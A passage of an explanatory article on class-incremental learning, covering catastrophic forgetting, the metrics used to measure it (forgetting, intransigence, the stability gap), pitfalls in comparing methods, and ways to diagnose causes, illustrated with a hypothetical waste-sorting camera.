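# Forgetting and Trustworthiness in Class-Incremental Learning

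## What it means to add classes to a trained model

Class-incremental learning trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, when the classes arrive over time. After each round of training, the model has to distinguish all the classes it has seen so far, usually with little or none of the earlier training data. Neural networks do this badly, because they tend to forget old classes when training continues on new ones alone. Researchers call severe forgetting of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Class-incremental learning is part of continual learning, the study of models that keep learning from changing data. *Class Incremental Learning from First Principles* (Ashtekar, Zhu and Honavar, 2025) describes the class-incremental setting as the one where most of the recent work has gone.

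In a hypothetical waste-sorting plant, a model uses a camera above the conveyor belt to identify items. It first learns to recognize glass and batteries. Some months later it learns paper and metal as well, and later still plastic and textiles. Each pair of classes learned together is a task, and the round of training that adds it is an update. Some mistakes are more serious than others, because a missed battery can start a fire in the shredder, while a shirt in the paper bale is only a nuisance.

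### How a neural classifier reaches its answer

The model has two parts, a feature extractor and a classifier head. The feature extractor, by far the larger part, turns an image x into a vector of features, φ(x). The classifier head is the last layer and holds one weight vector, wₖ, for each class k. The score for class k, called its logit, is the dot product zₖ = wₖ · φ(x).

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

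pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over every class in the head, so the classes compete for a fixed total. Suppose a photograph of a battery yields a logit of 3 for battery and 1 for glass. Softmax gives battery 88% and glass 12%, and the camera reports a battery. (Some versions first divide all logits by a constant, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing their order.)

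Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. For the photograph above, the loss is 0.13 if the object is a battery and 2.13 if it is glass, so confident mistakes give the largest losses. Gradient descent computes how the loss on a small batch of images would change if each weight in the network moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this step thousands of times. The loss is computed only on the images in the batches, so if no batch contains a battery, no term in the loss rewards the model for still recognising one.

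### The definition, and two easier neighbours

*Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem as a sequence of training sets D₁, D₂, D₃, …, one for each task. Each set Dₜ has its own set of classes Yₜ, and no class appears in two tasks. During update t, the model has access only to Dₜ. It is then tested on inputs from all classes seen so far, Y₁ ∪ Y₂ ∪ … ∪ Yₜ, and the aim is to minimise the expected share of wrong answers over all of them. One output layer covers the whole union. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this setting from related ones by the condition that task labels are available in training but not at test time, so the model isn't told which task an input comes from.

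Without a task label, adding classes can change a prediction even when the old logits stay the same. After the second update, the camera's head also produces logits for paper and metal. Suppose the same battery photograph still scores 3 for battery and 1 for glass, and now scores 0 for paper and 3.5 for metal (many batteries have a metal case). Battery drops to 35%, metal gets 58%, and the battery goes into the metal bin. With a label showing that the object came from the first task, the model would have compared only glass and battery, and battery would still have had its 88%.

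That second situation is task-incremental learning. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, set out the distinctions formally. Write X for the inputs, C for the tasks and Y for the possible answers within a task:

- In task-incremental learning the model has to learn a mapping X × C → Y. It receives the task label along with the image.
- In domain-incremental learning the mapping is X → Y. The answers stay the same from task to task and the inputs change. For the camera this would mean glass and batteries again, under new lamps or in a second plant with dirtier waste.
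- In class-incremental learning the mapping is X → C × Y. The model has to settle, in effect, both which task the object comes from and which class within that task. In practice most networks do it in one step, by choosing among all the classes at once.

With a task label, the plant could keep a separate network for each task, and forgetting would be impossible because no update would change an old network. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, the real difficulty in that setting is getting the tasks to help each other. Separate networks are not enough for class-incremental learning, because the model must also distinguish between classes that never appeared together in training. The camera learned to tell batteries from glass in one round and metal from paper in another, so it was never trained to tell a battery from a tin can.

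Which setting applies depends partly on what the model is used to predict. If the plant only used it to decide whether to pull an object off the belt, batteries would count as "pull" and everything else as "let pass", and new materials would be new inputs for the same two classes. Van de Ven and colleagues make the same observation about handwritten digits, where 0 and 2 belong to one class if the task is to tell odd from even and to two classes if the task is to identify the digit.

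Real updates often differ from the definition. Old classes may reappear in a later task, which Zhou and colleagues call blurry class-incremental learning and consider easier because the model can revisit them. Each new class may have only five images (few-shot), the number of images may vary greatly between classes (long-tailed), or the data may arrive in a stream that the model can pass over just once (online). Many methods also relax the ban on old data by storing a small number of old examples, known as exemplars.

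### From addition sums to deep networks

The problem became widely known through a small experiment, published by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, in which they taught a network to add. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, describes the network as having three layers, with 28 input units for the two digits and the arithmetic sign, 50 hidden units, and 24 output units for the answer. The network first trained on the 17 sums that contain a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right. It then trained only on sums that contain a two.

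*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first one to five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to none by the fifteenth. Murre gives 57% after a single run and 30% after two. French counts 1+2 and 2+1 among the twos, while Murre says McCloskey and Cohen left them out because the network had already learned them, but both accounts describe the same collapse. Murre also reports that no problem occurred when the network trained on sums drawn from the whole set, so the network had enough capacity for all the sums and failed because it learned them one group after the other.

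It is harder to say how much the network had really forgotten, because these early studies used a strict test that counted an answer as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment in 1989 and found that the network relearned sums with one faster than it learned a new set, sums with three, so some trace had survived. French adds that later work found forgetting that was not this shallow. The difference matters little to a sorting plant in the short term, since a camera that could quickly relearn batteries still misses them until it is retrained.

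Ratcliff found the same kind of loss in 1990, in networks of several types and sizes. These results were disturbing partly because they differed from how people forget. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded fairly gradually.

French treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of the stability-plasticity dilemma, a problem that any memory has. A system needs plasticity to learn new things and stability to keep what it has learned, and more of one tends to mean less of the other. A network with frozen weights keeps everything it has learned but can't learn anything new. A network that is free to change every weight to fit the latest data forgets what it learned earlier, as the 1989 network did. According to French, the single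 set of shared weights that causes this forgetting is also what lets such networks generalise.

The addition experiment was not strictly class-incremental, since the ones and the twos used the same output units and many of the same answers. Work on sets of classes that grow over many rounds came later. According to Zhou and colleagues, most work before deep learning handled a single new stage, and deep networks made long sequences of tasks and large image collections practical. Deep networks did not eliminate forgetting, which *Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Continual Learning in Visual Quality Inspection* (2026), a paper on factory inspection, still presents as a central challenge.

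### Two reference points

McCloskey and Cohen's network was trained in two ways, on everything together and on one group after another, and nearly every result in the field still falls between the results of these two approaches. Joint training, the upper reference point, uses the data of all tasks at once. Naive fine-tuning, the lower one, continues training on the new task alone and does nothing to protect the old classes. A useful method should perform well above naive fine-tuning and close to joint training.

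Van de Ven and colleagues tested both points in all three settings, using two benchmarks. Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, and Split CIFAR-100 divides a hundred classes of small colour photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. The figures are final accuracies in per cent, averaged over all tasks.

| Setting | Split MNIST, naive | Split MNIST, joint | Split CIFAR-100, naive | Split CIFAR-100, joint |
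|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.3 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 78.8 |
| Domain-incremental | 60.1 | 98.6 | 18.4 | 46.9 |
| Class-incremental | 19.9 | 98.2 | 7.7 | 49.8 |

The score of 19.9% on Split MNIST in the bottom row means that naive fine-tuning kept practically nothing of the first four tasks. A network that perfectly recognised the last two digits it learned and got every other digit wrong would score about 20%. On Split CIFAR-100, the equivalent limit is 10%, and the network scored 7.7%. The domain-incremental result on digits is also poor, since there are only two possible answers and random guessing would score about 50%.

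With joint training, on the other hand, the digits are nearly as easy in one setting as in another. That is not so for the photographs, where choosing among ten classes is simply easier than choosing among a hundred, so each naive score needs reading against the joint score in its own row. (Joint training is also not a strict ceiling. One method that trains on generated old data reached 79.1 in the task-incremental setting on CIFAR-100, against 78.8 for joint training, though a gap that small is within the noise.)

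These networks were small even in 2022, with two hidden layers of 400 units for the digits, so the numbers are not a reliable forecast for a current system. The gap between the settings still affects how people report results. *Incremental Learning Methodologies for Addressing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Serra-Perello and Ortiz, 2025), for example, compares methods separately for task-incremental and class-incremental learning. A good task-incremental score is weak evidence that a method will work in a camera that has no task labels.

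### Why not simply train on everything again?

Retraining on all the data, old and new, is often the right choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the problem easy to address, but object to the computing and storage it requires and the risk to privacy. The total computation grows faster than the number of tasks because each update trains on all the earlier data again. With tasks of equal size, three rounds of joint training process six tasks' worth of data, and ten rounds process 55. Training on each task's data only once would process three and ten.

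Storage is a weaker reason for a plant like the invented one, whose photographs of rubbish would fit on an ordinary disk. It matters more for a small device on the factory floor or for a data stream that never stops. Privacy can rule out keeping data altogether, as with medical images that a hospital has to delete. A firm may also lose the right to train on licensed images when the licence expires, even if it keeps the model it trained on them. In these last two cases, joint training is still useful as a comparison in the laboratory, but the operator cannot do it.

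Commercial software already supports this kind of update. HALCON, a machine-vision package from the Munich company MVTec, has included a feature for it since version 25.11, released in November 2025. MVTec's manual page *Continual Learning* describes a classifier trained on three classes that then learns a fourth, bananas, from banana images alone. The user starts from a pretrained or already trained network, converts it once, and can then extend it as often as needed. Each extension uses only new images, and according to the manual, the user must not add the old training images again. The software appends the new class to the existing list, so a third class becomes number 2 after numbers 0 and 1, and a single model chooses among all the classes. The user can also add new images of an existing class, for instance after a change of lighting or supplier, so the product combines class-incremental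 and domain-incremental learning.

In its press release, MVTec (2025) says that five to ten images are typically enough, that an ordinary processor is sufficient, and that the method is "resistant" to catastrophic forgetting. That would put it close to the demanding few-shot version of the problem. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) introduced the feature in the company's own words. Neither the manual page nor the press release gives an accuracy figure for old classes after an extension, so for now the resistance is the company's claim. According to the manual, users can evaluate the model on several data sets, one for the original classes and another for the added ones. A plant that has kept a few hundred labelled photographs of batteries can therefore test the claim by running them through the model before and after each update.

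## Measuring how much was forgotten

The simplest way to measure forgetting is to test the model on the same images, such as the battery photographs, before and after an update and compare the two accuracies. For many tasks and updates, researchers arrange the results in an accuracy matrix. Its entry a(k, j) is the share of test images from task j that the model classifies correctly after update k. The model must never have trained on these images, and it gets no task label.

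Suppose the sorting camera produced this matrix:

| | Glass and batteries | Paper and metal | Plastic and textiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 | 0.95 | | |
| After update 2 | 0.70 | 0.93 | |
| After update 3 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Each column shows the accuracy on one task through the later updates, and the diagonal (0.95, 0.93, 0.94) gives the accuracy on each task when it was new. This camera learns new materials well, but its accuracy on them drops quickly with later updates.

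### From the matrix to single numbers

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

Aₖ = [a(k, 1) + a(k, 2) + … + a(k, k)] / k

For the camera, A₃ = (0.55 + 0.68 + 0.94) / 3 = 0.723. Every task has the same weight, however many images it has. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) computes accuracy over all the test images at once, which gives the same result only if the tasks have test sets of the same size.

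Average incremental accuracy is the mean of these averages over all updates so far, (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₖ) / k. The camera had A₁ = 0.95, A₂ = 0.815 and A₃ = 0.723, so its average incremental accuracy is 0.829. That is about eleven points above A₃ because it includes the early stages, when there were few classes to confuse. It summarizes every version of the model so far, but someone about to install the latest version needs the last row.

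Neither average shows where the errors came from. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore proposed a forgetting measure. For each old task j, it takes the best accuracy the model ever had on that task and subtracts the current one:

fⱼ = max[a(j, j), …, a(k−1, j)] − a(k, j)

Fₖ = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ₋₁) / (k − 1)

The camera's accuracy fell by 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 on glass and batteries and by 0.93 − 0.68 = 0.25 on paper and metal, so average forgetting is F₃ = (0.40 + 0.25)/2 = 0.325. The average leaves out the newest task because the model hasn't been trained on anything since.

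Backward transfer, an earlier measure by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, is the current accuracy on a task minus the accuracy just after the model learned it, averaged over the old tasks. This is the mean of a(k, j) − a(j, j), here −0.325. Its sign is opposite to that of forgetting, so a positive value would mean that later training had improved accuracy on the old tasks. The two measures also differ in size when accuracy on a task rises and then falls. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on a first task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3, measured from the peak, while backward transfer is −0.2. Some later papers use the name "forgetting" for the version without the peak, so a reported value is ambiguous without its formula.

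The last of these measures is intransigence, the failure to learn new things. It compares the model with joint training:

Iₖ = a*(k) − a(k, k)

Here a*(k) is the accuracy of joint training on task k. If joint training would have reached 0.96 on plastic and textiles, the camera's intransigence is 0.02.

Joint training also helps interpret the forgetting score. The camera chose between two classes after update 1 and among six after update 3, so the test on glass and batteries became harder. If a jointly trained model scored 0.90 on them when choosing among all six classes, then 0.05 of the lost 0.40 comes from the harder test, and no method of preventing forgetting should be expected to recover it.

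Part of the gap to joint training arises because the data comes in instalments, whether or not they bring new classes. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, split CIFAR-100 into ten parts in two ways. In one version each part held ten new classes, and in the other each part was a balanced sample of all hundred. They trained a replay method, Dark Experience Replay++, on the parts in turn. Its accuracy was 53.0% with new classes and 63.4% with balanced samples, against 73.7% for training on everything at once. Splitting the data therefore accounted for about half the loss. On Tiny ImageNet, another image collection, it accounted for 47%.

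### A model that refuses to learn

A camera that never changed after update 1 would keep its 0.95 on glass and batteries but get every newer material wrong. Its forgetting would be exactly zero, because it would lose nothing on the first task and have nothing to lose on the second. The opposite camera would learn each new pair of materials to 0.95 and completely forget all earlier pairs.

| | Final average accuracy | Average incremental accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
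|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera from the example | 0.723 | 0.829 | 0.325 | 0.02 |
| Never learns | 0.317 | 0.581 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Forgets everything | 0.317 | 0.581 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The two useless cameras have the same average, but a plant worried about battery fires would much prefer the one that never learns anything new. That camera has the best forgetting score in the table, and the camera that forgets everything has the best intransigence score, so no single column is enough to choose between models.

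Real methods show the same pattern in a milder form. Chaudhry and colleagues trained networks on split MNIST with and without elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for old tasks. They also trained both versions with ten stored images per old class.

| Training on split MNIST | Final average accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 38.0% | 0.62 | 0.29 |
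| EWC | 55.8% | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Plain training with stored images | 73.7% | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| EWC with stored images | 79.7% | 0.14 | 0.22 |

EWC on its own forgot the least, but mainly because it learned so little of the later digits. Adding ten images per class nearly doubled its forgetting score but raised its accuracy by 24 points. A team that chose methods by forgetting score alone would have rejected the more accurate version.

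Intransigence can also be misleading. On CIFAR-100, plain training with 25 stored images per class had an intransigence of −0.3, meaning it did far better on the newest classes than joint training. Its final average accuracy was 12.9% and its forgetting was 0.64, so it more likely predicted the newest classes far too often than benefited from earlier learning. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute negative values to such a benefit, which they call positive forward transfer.

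### The stability gap

All the figures so far come from tests at the end of an update. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested their models after every training step. They found that accuracy on old tasks collapsed within a few steps of starting a new task and then partly recovered. They called this drop and partial recovery the stability gap, which the usual end-of-update tests had missed.

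Their main experiments used experience replay, which combines each batch of new images with an equally large batch of stored old ones. On MiniImagenet, a set of photographs in 100 classes that they split into 20 tasks, final average accuracy was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy each old task reached averaged 0.5%. On a five-task split of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, every old task fell to zero accuracy at some point. They picked the settings with the highest final accuracy, so poor tuning can't explain these drops.

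To quantify this, De Lange and colleagues defined the average minimum accuracy (min-ACC). For each old task, it takes the lowest accuracy at any step since the model finished learning that task, then averages these minima. Worst-case accuracy (WC-ACC) combines it with the current accuracy on the newest task, in proportion to the number of tasks:

WC-ACC = (1/k) · a(k, k) + (1 − 1/k) · min-ACC

If accuracy on the camera's old tasks had briefly fallen to 0.20 and 0.30, min-ACC would be 0.25 and worst-case accuracy would be 0.48, compared with a final average accuracy of 0.723.

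These measures depend on how often the model is tested and on the size of the test set. On split MNIST, min-ACC was 73.0% with a test at every step but 91.3% with a test every hundred steps, because the less frequent tests missed most of the drop in accuracy. Small test sets exaggerate drops because the minimum tends to select accuracy estimates that are low by chance. The largest measured drop within a hundred steps was 20.8 points with the full test set, 21.2 with 1,000 images per task and 27.8 with 100.

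De Lange and colleagues attribute the gap to the gradients. When an update begins, the model already fits its old data, so the loss on the stored images is almost flat and its gradient is close to zero. The new images produce a large gradient, which alone determines the first few steps and moves the weights away from the old solution. The loss on the stored images rises, and only after this rise is its gradient large enough to pull the weights back, so the model relearns part of what it lost. The same reasoning applies to a penalty on changed weights, which is zero until the weights have moved, and to distillation, where the old and new models give identical outputs at first.

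The experiments broadly agree with this account. The gap appeared with EWC, a related penalty method called synaptic intelligence, and the distillation method Learning without Forgetting, although these three were tested only in task-incremental and domain-incremental settings. It was larger still with Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), a method that adjusts any step that would raise the loss on stored examples. That result is harder to explain, because GEM uses the direction of the gradients and not their size, and the paper explains it only partly. Dissimilar tasks widened the gap. With rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 points and min-ACC by 25.1.

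#### Keeping all the old data does not remove it

Too few stored images can't fully explain the gap, because storing every image on split MNIST made it smaller but didn't remove it. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, examined this case more closely by training on all the data from every task so far, while starting each update from the previous weights. On rotated digits, accuracy on the old tasks fell to an average minimum of 86.7% and ended at an average of 97.5%. On split CIFAR-100, the figures were 22.5% and 32.2%. Even a perfect stand-in for the old data is therefore not enough to prevent the gap, and the path that training takes through the possible weights matters too.

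Min-ACC can be low even without a sudden fall in accuracy, because accuracy on an old task can start low and climb as joint training continues. In runs that made only one pass over the photographs, Hess and colleagues saw no clear gap in the accuracy curves, yet on one benchmark the minimum was 14 points below the final average. It therefore helps to look at the accuracy curve as well when reporting min-ACC.

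Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, extended the finding to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Their agents balanced a pole on a cart in three tasks with the same physics and rewards but differently transformed sensor readings, and kept access to every earlier task. They tested four standard algorithms with 50 random starts each. With all four, performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply after at least one change of task, then partly or fully recovered. These are toy problems, and the agent receives a task label, so the results show that the effect is widespread but not how large it would be in a large system. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) mentions reports of the gap in large language models.

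Forgetting during an update may be avoidable. For two of the four algorithms, Pusch and colleagues moved the weights in a straight line from the solution before an update to the one after it. Performance on the first task stayed high throughout, so there was a path that avoided the forgetting, but training didn't follow it. Finding such a path in practice is harder. Hess and colleagues combined replay with GEM's way of adjusting steps, which helped slightly on rotated digits but cut final accuracy on split CIFAR-100 from 22.8% to 7.1%. The 2025 paper on gain neuromodulation proposes a different update rule for the same purpose.

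How much this gap matters depends on how the sorting plant installs updates. If the plant trains a copy and replaces the working model only when training has finished, the copy sorts no batteries during its weak phase. The gap becomes dangerous if the model keeps sorting while it trains, or if an update is too short for the model to recover.

### How comparisons mislead

Scores from different papers are seldom comparable. Van de Ven and colleagues got 19.9% with naive fine-tuning on split MNIST, while Chaudhry and colleagues got 38.0%. Both used the same digits in the same pairs, but their networks and training settings differed. Chaudhry and colleagues also ran iCaRL, a well-known replay method, on CIFAR-100 and got 9.5%, far below what its developers had reported. Chaudhry's group suspects that its smaller network was the cause. Running all the methods in one laboratory on one network removes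 this problem, but three other problems remain.

#### Unequal memory

A method that stores more images usually has an advantage. Two methods that both report 2,000 exemplars may still store different numbers of images during training. If a method keeps 20 images per class, it reaches 2,000 only after the model has learned 100 classes. If it keeps a fixed total of 2,000, the first ten classes get 200 images each, and fewer as more classes are added. The fixed total makes the early updates easier and raises average incremental accuracy.

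Other methods store no images but enlarge the network, and Zhou and colleagues object that the usual comparisons don't count the extra memory. They recommend giving every method the same total memory budget for images and model together. A small feature extractor with half a million weights, at four bytes each, takes two megabytes, as much as about 650 uncompressed colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. A method that adds one such extractor in each of nine updates uses as much memory as about 5,900 images, so comparing it with a replay method that keeps 2,000 images is weak evidence of which approach is better.

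The storage budget can also change the ranking. Chaudhry and colleagues found that plain training with stored images matched the more elaborate methods at 20 images per class on MNIST and at 200 on CIFAR-100, which is 40% of the CIFAR-100 training data and more than most studies would allow. A plant with a large disk may therefore gain little from a method that ranked first under a tight limit.

#### A single class order

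The camera's six materials, arriving two at a time, could have come in 90 orders. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested all 90 in *The Lie of the Average*, using six CIFAR-100 classes split into three tasks. With one recent method, accuracy differed by up to 20% between the easiest and hardest orders. A hundred classes split into ten tasks can come in about 10⁹² orders, and most papers try three to five.

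According to Lai and colleagues, three random class orders tend to overestimate the mean and badly underestimate the variance. The claim about the mean can't hold in general, since a random sample is as likely to contain hard orders as easy ones, and elsewhere in the paper they report errors in both directions. They are right about the variance, because their formula for the usual practice divides by three where an unbiased estimate would divide by two, which gives on average only two-thirds of the true variance. Three draws will also rarely include an extreme order.

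Their remedy, called EDGE, tests an easy order, a hard order and a random one. It estimates which classes are alike from a language model's representation of their names. The hard order puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task, while the easy order puts them in successive tasks. Most of the methods they tested did better when successive tasks were alike, which fits the finding that dissimilar tasks widen the stability gap. One might have expected the reverse, because the model never trains on classes from different tasks side by side.

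#### Settings tuned on the future

Every method has hyperparameters, settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the size of each step or the strength of a penalty. Researchers usually run the whole sequence of tasks with many settings, keep the best, and report the result on that same sequence. The settings chosen for update 2 then depend on data from updates 3 to 10, which a developer would not yet have. Cha and Cho add that many studies tuned directly on their test data.

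In Cha and Cho's alternative, the developer tunes a method on one sequence of tasks, then applies the chosen settings unchanged to a second sequence with the same number of tasks but different classes. Cha and Cho tried 30 random combinations of settings per method, each with five class orders, and ran more than 8,000 experiments in all.

One test used two separate sets of 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On the first set, which was used for tuning, newer methods generally beat older ones, as in the published literature. On the second set, FOSTER and MEMO, two methods from 2022, did clearly worse than three older ones from 2019 and 2020. A third recent method, BEEF, sometimes failed to train at all. DER, a method from 2021 that adds a feature extractor for every task, performed well in most comparisons, but its size grows in proportion to the number of tasks,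 so its performance must again be weighed against its memory use. Methods that start from a pretrained network showed similar reversals. EASE, then the newest of these, often did worse than the older RanPAC, which was itself unstable on some unfamiliar data.

Thirty random combinations explore two settings far more thoroughly than they explore ten, so the test also penalises methods that are hard to tune. This is arguably fair for someone choosing a method, since a plant has no larger tuning budget than a laboratory. But a poor result doesn't prove that the underlying idea is bad.

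Developers do have realistic ways to choose settings. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that tuning on the first task alone did about as well on common benchmarks as more elaborate schemes under the same limits. The method in *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) adjusts the settings before each update, using only the new task's data. It first records the best accuracy that ordinary training can reach on the new classes, then uses this as a reference for choosing how strongly to protect the old ones. The paper acknowledges that without old data, the developer can't see directly how a setting affects forgetting. A plant that keeps labelled photographs of its old materials can at least check this before it installs the updated model.

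### A minimum set of figures

Accuracy does not cover everything (calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and correctness, and negative flips, cases that only the old model got right, need their own figures). For forgetting itself, the developer of an update should report at least:

- **The full accuracy matrix**, with the number of test images behind each entry. With 300 battery photographs and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is still about three points either way. Classes whose errors are costly need their own rows, because 0.55 on glass and batteries could mean that the camera finds all the glass and one battery in ten.
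- **Final average accuracy**, next to the results of joint training and naive fine-tuning with the same network and data.
- **Forgetting and intransigence together**, with their formulas.
- **The lowest accuracy on old tasks during training**, with the interval between tests, if the model works while it learns or if the update is short.
- **Total memory and training time**, counting stored images and added weights in the same unit.
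- **The spread over several class orders**, including one chosen to be hard, and the worst result as well as the mean.
- **How the developer chose the hyperparameters**, and on which data.

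## Finding out why the model forgot, and which classes and groups lost most

The sorting camera's accuracy on glass and batteries fell from 0.95 to 0.55 over two updates, and the right repair depends on what went wrong inside the network. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning: survey and performance evaluation on image classification*, list four causes of forgetting. Two of them, drifting weights and the drifting activations that result, are close enough to test for together. That leaves three:

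- Feature drift. Training on new classes changes the feature extractor, so a battery photograph no longer produces the features that the head learned to recognise.
- Task-recency bias. The head gives the newest classes higher logits than the older ones, even for images of old classes.
- Inter-task confusion. The model never trained on batteries and tin cans together.

Drift also harms models that receive a task label, while the other two causes are specific to class-incremental learning.

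### Reading the confusion matrix

The cheapest test uses predictions the plant already has. A confusion matrix counts, for each true class, how often the model chose each possible answer. Suppose the plant tested the camera after update 3 on 100 photographs of glass and 100 of batteries:

| True class | Glass | Battery | Paper | Metal | Plastic | Textiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 90 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
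| Battery | 1 | 20 | 1 | 62 | 15 | 1 |

The accuracy on the task is still 0.55, but the camera recognises nine in ten glass objects and only one in five batteries. It labels most of the misclassified batteries as metal, a class added in update 2. A head biased only towards the latest task would have labelled them as plastic or textiles, so the first explanation to check is confusion between batteries and metal, perhaps with some recency bias towards plastic. Masana and colleagues show strong recency bias on CIFAR-100, where the errors after naive fine-tuning are concentrated in the confusion matrix columns for the last task. This concentration is much weaker when training includes 2,000 exemplars.

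The matrix isn't conclusive, since drifted features could also make batteries look like metal.

### Comparing head weights and logits

Recency bias comes from how cross-entropy trains the head. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. When the camera trains on a plastic bottle, the battery class has y = 0, so one step of gradient descent changes its weight vector by −η · p(battery) · φ(x), where η is the learning rate. This moves the battery vector away from the features of the bottle, and the batch has no battery photographs to move it back. In the many networks whose features are never negative, this step can't raise the battery logit for any image, including images of batteries.

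Training on new classes also damages the features. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) derives the gradient for the features and finds a term that pushes features away from the weight vectors of old classes whenever new images activate them. The target of zero for every old class on every new image therefore contributes to both recency bias and feature drift. Masana and colleagues found that without exemplars, computing the loss over the new classes alone caused significantly less forgetting than computing it over all classes.

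To test for the bias, the plant can compare the average length of the old and new weight vectors, and the average logit of each class over a test set with equally many images of each. It can also subtract a constant from all the new logits and see how many old errors disappear. The battery photograph that scored 3 for battery and 3.5 for metal would come out right if the metal logit were 0.6 lower, though some real tin cans would then end up as batteries. If a small constant recovers many batteries at little cost, the head is probably at fault. (Head-correction methods build a similar adjustment into the model.)

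### Retraining only the head

A linear probe tests the features separately from the model's classification head. The developer freezes the feature extractor, trains a new linear head on labelled images, and measures its accuracy. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines representation forgetting as the drop in probe accuracy on an old task after an update.

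The amount of forgetting in the head can differ greatly from the amount in the features. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call forgetting "shallow" if a new head can undo it and "deep" if it can't. They trained two kinds of network on three image collections with varying amounts of replay. Replaying a small store of old images was enough to keep the old classes separable in the features, but the model's own head matched the probe only when replay covered nearly all the old data. Their explanation is that many different boundaries perfectly separate a handful of stored images, but most don't match the boundary that would separate the full classes. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting.

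A good probe score doesn't prove that the model remembers anything, however. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) trained a network on a split CIFAR-100 sequence with plain training and no replay. Probe accuracy on the fifth task soon fell back to its level before the network had trained on that task. The remaining accuracy came from features that were useful for the task even without training on it. Similarly, when Lanzillotta and colleagues trained without replay, the average features of old classes shortly after a change of task had as little in common with the features of the current classes as those of classes the network had never seen. A developer who wants to know what the model retained should therefore also probe a copy saved before it trained on the old task. A plant that only needs to recognize batteries again can skip this, since a new head helps wherever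 the features came from.

If the features have drifted, layer stitching can show at which depth the old network can no longer use the updated network's activations. *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) runs old test images through the updated network up to layer n, passes the result to layer n + 1 of the old network, and measures the accuracy for each n.

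#### Telling drift from confusion

The probe can't show whether poor features for batteries were once good and drifted, or never distinguished batteries from metal. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, separate the two cases by saving a copy of the feature extractor after every stage of training. They join the features of all the copies and train one linear head on them with all the data. This keeps everything the copies learned, so if the ensemble still does worse than a model trained on the accumulated data, forgetting can't explain the difference.

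Their demonstration used handwritten digits. The first task was to tell odd from even digits in clean images, and the second was to tell small from large digits in noisy ones. The test combined the two by using noisy images for the odd-even task. The ensemble beat naive fine-tuning, and joint training beat the ensemble. The network had learned to handle noise, but only for the task it was training on at the time. Joint training also beat the ensemble when they split ordinary image collections into four random chunks, with no new classes. The result depends on how well an ensemble stands in for a single model that forgets nothing. One model might combine old and new knowledge better than a linear head on joined features, although Hess, Jha and colleagues tested for this and found the effect minor.

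With these tests, the plant could divide up its loss on batteries. Suppose the figures were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy on batteries |
|---|---|
| Updated camera | 0.20 |
| New head on its frozen features | 0.70 |
| New head on the features of all saved copies | 0.78 |
| Joint training | 0.90 |

The head would account for 0.50 of the 0.70 gap between the camera and joint training, drift for 0.08, and never having seen the materials together for 0.12. This division is approximate because the causes interact and the joined features give the head a larger input, which is why Hess, Jha and colleagues compress them to the original size. Making the division requires labelled photographs of old materials to train the new heads, separate from those used for testing, so a plant that has deleted all its old images can't do it.

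### Which task, and which class within it

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, divide the error differently, by splitting the prediction itself. For a photograph x of a battery:

P(battery | x) = P(battery | first task, x) × P(first task | x)

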